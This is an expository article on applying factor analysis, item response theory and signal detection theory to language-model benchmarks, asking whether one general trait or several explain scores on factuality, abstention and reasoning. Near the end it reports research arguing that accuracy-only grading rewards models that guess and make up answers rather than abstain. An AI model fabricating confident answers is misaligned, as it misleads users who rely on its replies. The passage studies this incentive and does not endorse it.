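
In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst states which tests belong to which trait before fitting anything, and then checks how well the best version of that model reproduces the observed correlations. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compare six such models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, using more than 4,000 submissions. Four of the six cover most of the hypotheses about reliability:

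- One factor behind all the scores.
- Correlated factors, one for each group of tests.
- A second-order factor: each group of tests still has its own trait *f*, but a general trait *g* produces the correlations between these traits, so that *f* = γ*g* + a part specific to that trait.
- A bifactor model: every test depends directly on *g* and also on a narrower trait that is unrelated to *g*.

A fifth model in the comparison gives each benchmark its own trait and sets all correlations between these traits to zero.

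Fitting a model returns a misfit statistic, χ² (chi-squared), and its degrees of freedom, the number of observed correlations minus the number of values the analyst estimated. Two common indices rescale it. For *n* models,

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (*n* − 1))],

with a negative numerator counted as zero. RMSEA is the misfit per degree of freedom, and a conventional cutoff for good fit is 0.06 or less. CFI compares the excess χ² − df with that of a baseline in which no tests correlate:

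CFI = 1 − (excess misfit of the model) / (excess misfit of the baseline).

Values of 0.95 or more conventionally count as good, and Kearns cites 0.90 as the limit of acceptable fit.

In the four-test example with *c* = 0.6 and two traits whose true correlation is 0.80, the best single factor implies a correlation of about 0.53 between the abstention tests, but the true figure is 0.70. If the correlations in a sample of 134 models exactly match the example, χ² is about 26 on 2 degrees of freedom, and the analyst can confidently reject one factor. RMSEA is 0.30, which indicates very poor fit, but CFI is 0.92, which many researchers would accept.

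With 20 models and the same correlations, χ² is only 3.7 (p ≈ 0.16) and CFI rises to 0.96. A researcher who looked only at the χ² test and CFI would report that one trait fits well. But if *c* is 0.1, 20 models are enough to reject a single trait (p ≈ 0.002).

Large samples create the opposite problem. Almost any simple statistical model is slightly wrong, and with data from thousands of language models, the χ² test detects even trivial errors. The Personality Project's textbook chapter on factor models describes a view, held by Cattell among others, that any dataset reflects more factors than it has variables and that researchers can only hope to estimate the major ones. On this view, the useful question is whether a second trait is big enough to matter, and a p-value does not measure that.

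The conventional fit cutoffs do not settle whether one trait is enough either. Hardy and colleagues note that they come from simulations with 200 to 500 respondents and fewer than 30 variables. In their own data, the one-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.059, just within the cutoff, but a CFI of 0.76. None of the six models reached a CFI of 0.90.

Hardy and colleagues also checked how much of the fit came from the models' flexibility by randomly reassigning items to benchmarks and refitting the models. The bifactor model had a CFI of 0.84 with the true labels and about 0.80 with the random ones. Even with random labels, a general factor plus six group factors fitted better than one factor alone, and about as well as six correlated factors with the correct labels. A bifactor model can therefore beat a one-factor model without giving good evidence that the narrower traits are the ones the analyst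 named. The drop in fit after shuffling the labels is better evidence, and it was small here.

### How general is the general factor?

If there is a general factor, omega hierarchical (ω_h) is the share of the variance in a total score that comes from it:

ω_h = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total score.

The variance of the total score is the sum of all entries in the correlation table, which is 11.8 for *c* = 0.6. If the general factor affects both traits equally, its loadings are about 0.80 on each reasoning test and 0.75 on each abstention test. These loadings sum to 3.10 across the tests, so ω_h = 3.10² / 11.8 ≈ 0.81. For *c* = 0.1, the loadings fall to about 0.33 and 0.31, the variance of the total score is 7.8, and ω_h ≈ 0.21.

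Cronbach's alpha, the most common estimate of score precision, is 0.65 for the second set of tests. Barely a fifth of the variance in the total of the four scores comes from a general factor, though a casual reader might take this alpha as mild support for adding the scores together. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a high alpha shows that items have something in common, but not that they measure one thing.

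Omega hierarchical (ω_h) depends on which tests the analyst includes. With eight reasoning tests and two abstention tests, the factor that accounts for most of the correlations will mainly represent reasoning. Calling it "general" would be a mistake, and a high ω_h would reflect the lopsided choice of tests.

With only three traits, three correlated traits and a general trait behind three narrower ones fit equally well, however many language models are tested. The general factor has three loadings, and the three correlations between the traits determine them completely, leaving no data to test the factor against. Suppose that reasoning and factuality correlate at 0.7, and that each correlates with abstention at 0.3. A second-order general factor reproduces these correlations exactly with loadings of 0.84 on reasoning, 0.84 on factuality and 0.36 on abstention.

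A fourth trait, such as refusal, would help, because four loadings would then have to account for six correlations. Even with three traits, the bifactor model is a little more testable if each trait has several tests, because it lets the general trait affect tests of the same narrower trait in different proportions. But that freedom also lets the model fit shuffled labels.

### Multidimensional IRT and held-out responses

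Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) works directly with passes and fails. With two traits, the usual version gives the chance of passing an item as

P(pass) = σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *d*),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the item's discriminations on the two traits and *d* sets how easy it is. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) calls this a compensatory model, because a high level of one trait can make up for a low level of the other. Its non-compensatory alternative multiplies separate chances of success:

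P(pass) = σ(*a*₁(θ₁ − *b*₁)) × σ(*a*₂(θ₂ − *b*₂)).

If both discriminations are 1, and *d* and both difficulties are 0, a model with θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = −3 passes half the time under the compensatory formula and about 4.5% of the time under the other formula. The difference could matter for a question with a false premise, where a model needs both enough knowledge to detect the problem and a strong enough tendency to point it out. Extensive knowledge would not help a model that always gives an answer.

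Adding traits always improves the fit to the responses used for fitting, so analysts hold some responses back for testing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, fits models with one to ten traits to 80% of the responses, predicts the other 20%, and repeats this with five random splits. It mainly compares the models by log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the fitted model gave to the observed outcome. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. If two traits predict the held-out responses no better than one, the second trait may be real but too weak to be useful. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found no consistent improvement in fit from using two to five traits within single benchmarks.

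The test's power to show whether one trait is enough depends on which data the analyst holds out. Scattered responses are fairly easy to predict, because the model's other answers on similar items are still in the data. Predicting scores on a whole held-out benchmark is much harder, and closer to what someone who relies on a leaderboard needs. Comparisons of prediction methods on held-out benchmarks are also noisy. Kearns held out 19 tasks in turn and predicted the scores from two kinds of ability estimate. One kind had a lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was well within chance (p = 0.64).

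A statistical model can predict well and still misrepresent how traits are related. For each of their six statistical models, Hardy and colleagues report the held-out AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted chance of passing than a randomly chosen fail. The AUC was 0.95 for unrelated factors (one for each benchmark), 0.90 for a single factor and 0.73 for correlated factors. But the unrelated factors fitted the correlations worst, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.34. They can predict well because a language model's other answers on the same benchmark provide most of the information needed, so ignoring the links between benchmarks makes the predictions only slightly worse.

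It also does not show that the traits are distinct. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) had a language model and human experts label mathematics questions with 35 abilities, then estimated all 35 for each of 41 models. Predictions on held-out questions had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89. These predictions are useful, but with barely more models than abilities, the data could not show that the 35 abilities are separate traits. The estimates were also unstable for abilities with fewer than ten questions.

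### Hazards particular to language models

Psychometricians developed these methods for tests with perhaps 50 items and thousands of test-takers, but AI researchers often have many more items than models. With 5,000 items and 134 models, pure noise produces a first eigenvalue of about (1 + √(5,000/133))² ≈ 51, so counting eigenvalues above 1 would give almost as many traits as there are models. Item-level statistical models also have at least two parameters per item, each estimated from only 134 passes and fails.

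Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *A Geometric Lens on LLM Abilities Through Joint Embedding Item Response Theory*, fitted the standard one-trait formula to 112 models and 3,000 questions. Many items had discriminations near or below zero. The fit also predicted that nearly all models would pass or nearly all would fail on 49% of items, but only 2.7% of items had such results. They conclude that a single ability cannot explain the data. That may be right, but these figures are weak evidence for it. A properly fitted curve reproduces each item's overall pass rate, so near-unanimous predictions on items with mixed results suggest that the fit was poor or that Yao and colleagues rounded the predictions to pass or fail. Discriminations estimated from 112 models can also fall below zero by chance.

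Simulation is a better guide to what a small sample can show. Sharma and Nadela (2026) had only 29 models in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, so they generated data with known traits for the same number of models and checked whether their methods would find those traits. The methods could detect clearly distinct abilities for different subjects but could not rule out small differences.

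Counting models is itself a problem, because many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned, merged or compressed copies of a few base models. A family of near-identical models that happens to be good at both reasoning and abstention can create a correlation on its own. The *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* study excluded such derivatives for this reason. If *m* is the family size, and models in a family correlate at *r*₁ on one trait and *r*₂ on the other, the effective number of models is roughly

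*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*₁ × *r*₂).

For 134 models in 20 equal families, with both correlations at 0.7, the effective sample size is only about 35. Analysts who want to keep all the models can calculate uncertainty by resampling whole families. When they split the data for prediction, they should keep each family on one side of the split.

Saturated items, which nearly all models pass, also cause problems. An analyst has to drop items that every model passes. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* keeps 13,382 of MMLU's 14,042 items after requiring that responses to each item vary in both collections of models. Items that only a few weak models fail are a bigger problem, because those few models can determine the correlations. Sharma and Nadela found that precision dropped sharply above the average trait level, where the strongest models are. A test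 like this mainly separates weak models from strong ones, which can make a single trait look dominant.

Finally, assuming the wrong curve between trait and score can make one trait look like two. Suppose one ability determines scores on an easy test and a hard one, but the easy score rises with ability only among weak models and the hard score only among strong ones. Plotted against each other, the two scores form a bent line, so an analysis that assumes a straight line gives a correlation below 1 and may add a factor for "hard tests". Comparing ranks instead of scores is a quick check, because a bend does not change the order of the models.

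An analysis can also miss traits if it assumes the wrong curve between traits and scores. Kearns fitted five factors to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks. With a straight line between factors and scores, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. With an S-shaped curve that also allowed for guessing, the three largest accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Both analyses used the same models and answers, so a result such as "one factor explains 72%" depends partly on the curve.

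### A joint test of factuality, abstention and reasoning

To apply all this to reliability, researchers would give the same models several tests of each trait. The tests must differ in format and scoring. Otherwise a trait might be nothing more than a talent for multiple choice, or for pleasing a particular judge. Psychometricians call this a multitrait-multimethod design, and a simple version could look like this:

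| | Multiple choice, scored with an answer key | Free text, scored by judges or a program |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Pick the true statement | Recall a name or date, with an answer required |
| Abstention | Questions with an "impossible to tell" option | Open questions, some without an answer |
| Reasoning | Science problems | Mathematics problems with a final answer |

The abstention tests must also include answerable questions, or a model that always declines would get a perfect score. Each trait should also be measured with its own set of questions. On AA-Omniscience, the shares of right, wrong, partial and missing answers add up to 100%, so a rise in one must lower another. Scores taken from the same responses will therefore correlate for purely arithmetical reasons.

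The six scores have 15 pairwise correlations. Three are between tests of the same trait in different formats, and these should be the highest. Six are between different traits in the same format, and six are between different traits in different formats. If correlations between different traits are clearly higher when the format is the same, format or scoring is contributing to them.

Suppose that the three traits are unrelated, but one judge grades all free-text answers and its quirks account for 30% of the variance in each score. The free-text scores would correlate at 0.3, and anyone who used only free-text tests would find a general factor with loadings of 0.55. The multiple-choice scores would correlate at zero and expose the mistake. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses judges from two model families, Llama and Qwen, to reduce this kind of bias. Agreement between them is reassuring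 but not decisive because, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes, two judges can have the same bias. An answer key or a program that checks answers is safer wherever the task permits it.

One test per cell is not enough to separate traits from formats statistically. The full model would have to estimate 16 unknowns from 15 correlations: six loadings on traits, six loadings on formats, three correlations between traits and one between formats. With two tests per cell, there are 66 correlations for 28 unknowns, and the analyst can then fit the rival models and compare their correlations between traits and their predictions of held-out responses.

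| Hypothesis | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| One trait | All correlations between traits close to 1, with narrow margins of error. Extra traits do not improve predictions, and reversals are no more frequent than in a one-trait simulation. |
| Three correlated traits | Correlations clearly above 0 and clearly below 1. Tests of the same trait correlate most highly even across formats, and shuffling the trait labels makes the fit much worse. |
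| A general trait plus narrower ones | The same pattern, plus a high ω_h for a balanced set of tests. A fourth trait correlates with the others as the general trait predicts. |
| Unrelated traits | Correlations close to 0, with narrow margins of error. |

A mixed result is quite possible. For instance, if reasoning and factuality correlate at 0.9 and abstention hardly correlates with either, two traits would describe the models better than one or three.

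The width of the margins depends mainly on the number of independent models, *n*. For a true correlation of zero, the 95% margin is approximately ±1.96 / √(*n* − 3), with a small adjustment in small samples.

| Independent models | 95% margin around a correlation of zero |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.44 |
| 29 | ±0.37 |
| 134 | ±0.17 |
| 385 | ±0.10 |

These margins apply to observed scores. Correcting for noise widens them, because it divides both the correlation and its margin by a number less than 1. In the four-test example that number is about 0.75, so the margin around a zero correlation between traits becomes ±0.23 with 134 models and ±0.59 with 20.

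If the observed cross-correlation is 0.6, the estimated range for the correlation between the traits with 134 models is about 0.64 to 0.93, which rules out a single trait. With 20 models, the range is 0.29 to above 1, so the data are compatible both with one trait and with two that are only weakly related. Adding questions makes each score more precise but does little to narrow this range. Narrowing it requires more models from different families.

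## The general factor in capability benchmarks

The best evidence that one trait underlies many scores comes from capability benchmarks, which test skills such as coding, mathematics and science. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran an exploratory factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten such benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Horn's parallel analysis retained only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores. All ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on this factor.

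| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Variance due to the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0.926 | 86% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.922 | 85% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 77% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 | 76% |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 0.861 | 74% |
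| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a command line | 0.834 | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 0.825 | 68% |
| τ-Bench | Conversations as a service agent | 0.818 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written questions | 0.768 | 59% |

These tests have little in common on the surface. If factuality and abstention behaved the same way, a buyer could learn most of what matters from one good test.

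Even with a factor this strong, benchmarks rank some models differently. The loadings imply a correlation of 0.87 between GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, so by the formula for reversed pairs, 16% of pairs of models change order between them. For τ-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, the implied correlation is 0.63, and 28% of pairs change order. Chance causes some of these reversals. The analysis did not compare a single factor with a general factor plus narrower ones, so it is unclear how much of the remainder reflects further traits.

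### A general factor with narrower traits

Hardy and colleagues did make that comparison, on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They found a strong general factor that was stable across different sets of items, but they call the assumption of a single trait untenable. They prefer the bifactor model, which adds one narrower trait per benchmark, although the shuffled labels showed that part of its better fit comes from its flexibility. The case for narrower traits would be stronger if those traits also related differently to facts about the models other than their scores.

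A tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers usually counted to measure a model's size, was associated with a rise of 1.05 units on the general trait. The trait specific to MMLU-Pro rose by 0.52, and the other five specific traits changed by 0.13 or less. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, showed a different pattern. Models with a chat template, a sign of such tuning, were 1.82 units higher on the trait specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions. They were 0.22 lower on the general trait and 1.03 lower on the trait specific to MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning about stories. The IFEval estimate was stable, but the MuSR estimate was not. Developers can apparently improve instruction following a great deal without raising the general trait.

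Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general trait, and this ranking correlated with the leaderboard's at 0.86. Of the models in the leaderboard's top 1%, about 90% were in the top 10% on the general trait, but only one was in the top 1%. If both measures followed a normal distribution with this correlation, about half should have been in the top 1% on the trait. Perhaps the highest-ranked models got there through gains on particular benchmarks, which count fully in an average but add little to the estimate of a general trait.

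### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and has declined since. The data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing. Only 19 models have scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond. Across these 19 models, the first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance.

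Part of that figure reflects the calendar. Newer models do better at nearly everything, and release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After Krakauer removed this trend, the benchmarks still correlated at 0.71 on average and the component's share fell to 77%. These two numbers express nearly the same fact. If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is

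(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*,

which is 77% for five tests and *r* = 0.71. A share of 77% sounds like near-total dominance, but at a correlation of 0.71 about a quarter of all pairs of models change places between two benchmarks.

The evidence for a decline comes from separate analyses of each period. The component's share was 92% for seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% for seven models from April to September 2024. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, it was 64% for the four latest models. Krakauer calls the results provisional, and samples of four and seven models are barely enough to establish a trend.

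No second component passed parallel analysis in any period or in the full sample. The full-sample result does little to support a single trait, because a second component could not have passed. The eigenvalues for five benchmarks add up to 5 and the largest was 4.50, so the second could not exceed 0.50, while the cutoff from random data was 1.48.

Krakauer also infers trade-offs between skills from the correlations that remain after subtracting the first component. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and their average is −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If five tests all correlate equally, removing the first component leaves every pair correlated at −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, even without any trade-off. Two of the positive correlations are more interesting: 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. They suggest one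 narrower trait for hard reasoning and another for routine execution, though 19 models are too few to establish either.

The lowest correlation in the study is 0.04, between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, which Krakauer takes to suggest that programming and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. Krakauer reports only that each pair of benchmarks was compared on at least five models. With five models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.04 runs from about −0.87 to 0.89. With nine, the number in the analysis of six benchmarks, it still runs from about −0.64 to 0.69. The loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues found across 156 models are much better evidence, and they instead imply a correlation of 0.76 between MMLU-Pro and a different programming test, LiveCodeBench.

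### Earlier studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to find such factors in language models. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large set of benchmarks, and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. With nearly as many tasks as models, the fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), though a Bayesian analysis also found three factors.

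Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample. According to Kearns, they started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They tried to group the tests into categories from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. Their final statistical model had a general factor with an average loading of 0.81, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and one narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. According to Krakauer, they preferred to describe the general factor as achievement rather than intelligence.

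In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reported a very different number of factors. Their eight factors include general language understanding, comprehension of long documents, truthful instruction following and graduate-level reasoning. They propose replacing the single aggregate score with a profile of the eight skills.

### Why the number of factors varies

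| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor and one narrower factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors |
| Hardy and colleagues | More than 4,000 | 6 | A general factor and one narrower factor per benchmark |
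| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Factor analysis can find a factor only if several of the tests depend on it. The language-modelling factor in the 2023 study came mainly from tests of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Instruction tuning correlated at −0.50 with that factor and at 0.44 with reasoning, so the analysis could easily distinguish the two factors. Haznitrama and colleagues used ten benchmarks, none of which tests next-word prediction, so their analysis could not have found a language-modelling factor.

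Maimon and colleagues used a much too generous rule for counting factors. They counted eigenvalues above 1 and required the factors to cover 85% of the variance, but with 44 tasks and 60 models, even unrelated scores would produce eigenvalues as high as about 3.5. They also required the factors to be uncorrelated. Rotating uncorrelated factors towards simple loadings tends to spread a general factor across several narrower ones, so the eight skills are not evidence against a general trait.

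The eight factors changed little when Maimon and colleagues left out 30% of the models at random. They also tried six, seven, nine and ten factors and judged eight the best description. They did not compare the eight skills with a general factor plus narrower ones in any of these checks. Some of the factors are also weak. The highest positive loading on the factor for social and ethical judgment is 0.38, which is 14% of the variance in that task.

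Task format may explain some of the separation between factors. The factor for general language understanding consists mostly of short classification tasks, while the one for long documents consists mostly of tasks with written answers graded by a judge model. The same test can also load on different factors in different studies. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, loaded on reasoning in the study by Burnell and colleagues. Maimon and colleagues used a version with written answers, which loaded on instruction following, while the difficult science questions of GPQA loaded on another factor.

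Percentages from different studies are not directly comparable. The 75% in Haznitrama and colleagues is a share of all the variance in the scores. The 72% in Kearns is the largest factor's share of only the variance that the factors explain together. The 90% in Krakauer comes from a principal component, not a factor.

An analyst can also keep the count at one by letting the remainders of two tests correlate. Suppose HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, has a loading of 0.8 on a general factor, and TruthfulQA has a loading of 0.7. The factor then implies a correlation of 0.56. If the observed correlation is only 0.40, the analyst can close the gap with a negative link between the remainders:

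(0.40 − 0.56) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ −0.37.

Among models at the same level on the general factor, those better at predicting ordinary text would then tend to repeat more misconceptions. The analysis would still nominally have one factor, but the link would account for some of what a second trait would otherwise explain.

### Size, compute and a common cause

A shared cause can produce a general factor without a general ability. Suppose training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, accounts for 75% of the variance in each of ten abilities that otherwise have nothing in common. Any two of them would correlate at 0.75. A factor analysis would find one factor with loadings of 0.87 that accounts for 75% of the variance, which is close to what Haznitrama and colleagues found. But if a developer improved a model's programming without using more compute, the model would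 not get better at science.

Kearns thinks something like this has happened, with model size as the shared cause. In the linear factor analysis, size accounted for 47% of the variance in the largest factor. After Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size predicted, the average rank correlation between the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Size therefore explains part of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remains.

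The thesis goes further and calls the dominant factor illusory, because it disappears in a statistical model that includes size. Comparing versions of that model does not support this conclusion, because switching from a straight line to an S-shaped curve had already broken up the factor before size was added. Adding size then changed the share of only one of the three largest factors, from 37% to 36%.

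Still, the number of parameters is a crude measure of what goes into a model. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data and how much their developers spend on later training. These differences probably explain some of the agreement that remains after adjusting for size or release date.

A general factor also does not need a single cause. Krakauer recalls Thomson's 1916 objection that tests may correlate simply because they sample overlapping sets of mental processes. Suppose each test draws at random on a fraction *p* of a very large number of small, independent skills that all matter equally. Two tests then share a fraction *p* of the skills they use, and their scores correlate at about *p*. With *p* = 0.75, ten tests would again appear to share one strong factor. This explanation may suit language models quite well, because they learn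 a huge number of patterns from largely the same texts.

Why benchmarks agree matters to someone who expects an improvement in one skill to carry over to another, or who compares models from companies with similar budgets. If differences in compute cause most of the agreement, benchmark rankings will agree much less among models with about the same compute. The cause hardly matters for predicting how a model will do on one more programming test.

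### Range restriction among the strongest models

People usually choose between a few leading models, while factor studies include everything from tiny models to the largest. Correlations shrink when the range of models narrows, a problem that psychometricians call range restriction. Write two scores in standard units as *x* and *y*, with a correlation of *r* across all models:

*y* = *r x* + √(1 − *r*²) *e*,

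where *e* is a remainder unrelated to *x*. Now keep only models whose spread (standard deviation) on *x* is a fraction *u* of the original. The part of *y* that depends on *x* shrinks with it, but the remainder does not. The correlation among the selected models is

*r u* / √(*r*²*u*² + 1 − *r*²).

For *r* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.3, this gives 0.27 / √(0.0729 + 0.19) ≈ 0.53.

| Spread compared with all models | Correlation | Approximate share of pairs that reverse |
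|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.72 | 25% |
| 30% | 0.53 | 32% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 44% |

A shortlist can realistically have 30% of the full leaderboard's spread in scores. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1% of models have about 31% of that spread. Two tests that look almost interchangeable on the full leaderboard would then rank roughly one in three pairs of top models in opposite orders.

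Range restriction could also account for much of the decline that Krakauer describes in the first component's share of the variance. Suppose five benchmarks all correlate at 0.9, which gives the first component a 92% share, as in the earlier period. If the spread of models on the common factor halves and nothing else changes, the correlations fall to 0.69 and the share falls to 75%, close to the 77% observed in the later period. Krakauer attributes the drop to real divergence between designs, such as models that specialise in code. A smaller spread is at least as plausible an explanation, because the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which leaves less room for models to differ.

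A lower correlation among top models therefore does not prove that they have more traits than weaker ones. If the remainder is mostly noise, the order of the top models on either test is largely luck, and longer tests would help. If it reflects lasting differences, such as one company's focus on code, a buyer should compare those differences. Psychometricians can reverse the formula to estimate the correlation across all models, but the lower figure is the relevant one for choosing between five leading models.

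### What the general factor leaves out

All ten benchmarks in the analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues reward correct answers or completed tasks, as do the six in the study by Hardy and colleagues. Neither set includes a test that distinguishes a wrong answer from no answer, as AA-Omniscience does. In the data that Kearns used, models could not abstain, because every question was multiple choice and the software recorded the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. Two models with the same knowledge would get the same score even if, in normal use, one declined to answer when it lacked the knowledge and the other made up an answer.

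Federiakin (2025) observes in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that benchmark developers tend to treat their questions as a sample of everything a skill involves, so they write a great many. This makes the standard error very small, but even an enormous set can systematically miss part of the skill, and adding more questions of the same kind does not fix that. Developers of psychological tests more often start by defining the trait and explaining in theory how it causes the answers.

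The general factor may not even cover all of reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual version of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.7, so the result does little more than justify a larger test.

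Adding a single abstention test to the ten benchmarks would not reveal a separate trait. If its scores were unrelated to all the others, its loading on the general factor would be zero and the factor's share of the variance would fall from 75% to 68%. Parallel analysis would still keep one factor, because the new test would contribute an eigenvalue of 1.0, which random data easily exceed. If there were two such tests and they correlated with each other at 0.7, the second eigenvalue would be 1.7, more than random data for 156 models would normally produce, and parallel analysis would keep a second factor.

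## Abstention as a decision separate from knowledge

A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or withhold an answer. Three properties of the model affect which of these happens:

- Knowledge is how often the model's best guess is right.
- Sensitivity is how well the model's confidence separates its right guesses from its wrong ones.
- The threshold is how confident the model has to be before it answers.

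Suppose model A answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 45 right and 10 wrong, and withholds 45 answers. B could be the same model as A with a higher confidence threshold for answering, even though it seems to know less and to be more careful. If B's best guess is also right on 60 questions, then B gave 45 of its 60 right guesses (75%) and 10 of its 40 wrong ones (25%).

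Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates sensitivity from the threshold. In its simplest version, confidence follows a normal distribution for right guesses and another, with a lower mean but the same spread, for wrong guesses. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of right guesses given) − z(share of wrong guesses given).

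The function z turns a share into the matching point on the standard normal distribution. For B, d′ = 0.67 − (−0.67) ≈ 1.35. A model that withholds answers at random has a d′ of 0. Raising the threshold lowers both shares but leaves d′ unchanged. A never withholds an answer, so its results contain no information about its sensitivity.

B's results alone do not show that its best guess is right on 60 questions, because the 45 withheld guesses are unknown. At least three quite different models could have produced the same scores:

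| Right if B had to answer all 100 | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.12 | 39% |
| 60 | 1.35 | 60% |
| 70 | 0.80 | 71% |

The threshold is the chance that a guess is right when the model is only just confident enough to give it. The shares of right, wrong and withheld answers add up to 100%, so they provide only two independent numbers for three unknowns. To find all three, testers must also ask the same questions and require an answer.

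A single abstention score has the same problem. B's hallucination rate is 10/55, or 18%. A model with the same knowledge that withheld 64% of its answers at random would get about 21 right and 14 wrong, giving it the same hallucination rate. The score doesn't show that B is fairly good at withholding the answers it would get wrong, while the other model has no such ability.

### The penalty for a wrong answer

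How high the threshold should be depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, where λ is the same ratio as *c* in the comparison of Fable 5.1 and Argon. If a model's best guess has a chance *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

*p* − λ(1 − *p*).

This is above zero when *p* > λ/(1 + λ). If confidence matches the true chance of being right, the best policy is therefore to answer only when confidence exceeds this threshold. The threshold is 0% for λ = 0, 50% for λ = 1 (the penalty in AA-Omniscience's Net Score), 75% for λ = 3 and 90% for λ = 9.

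Model A scores 60 − 40λ and model B scores 45 − 10λ, so A leads when the penalty λ is below 0.5 and B leads when it is above. If the two models have the same best guesses, A gets 15 of the 45 extra questions it answers right. That is one third, which is exactly the best threshold for answering when λ = 0.5. The models can therefore swap ranks without any difference in knowledge or sensitivity.

The next table shows how one model's results change as its threshold rises, using B's assumed knowledge (60 right guesses) and sensitivity (1.35). Model A's results are in the first row and B's are in the third.

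| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| 50% | 50.1 | 14.2 | 50 | 36 | 8 |
| 60% | 45 | 10 | 45 | 35 | 15 |
| 75% | 33.8 | 4.7 | 34 | 29 | 20 |

Most benchmarks use λ = 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models keep making things up. If only right answers earn credit, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so developers who choose models by such scores will favour models that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a passable answer containing a made-up claim. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) points out that a model that knows nothing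 scores about 25% on MMLU by guessing among the four options and 0% by abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that if a test does not state the penalty for wrong answers, no model is best in general unless it is always right. The ranking of models that sometimes err then depends partly on how well their confidence thresholds for answering happen to match the penalty the graders chose.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later produced the reversal in real models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they tested four models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. They compared each model with a more cautious version that answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The last column gives the penalty at which the two versions tie, calculated from the rounded scores.

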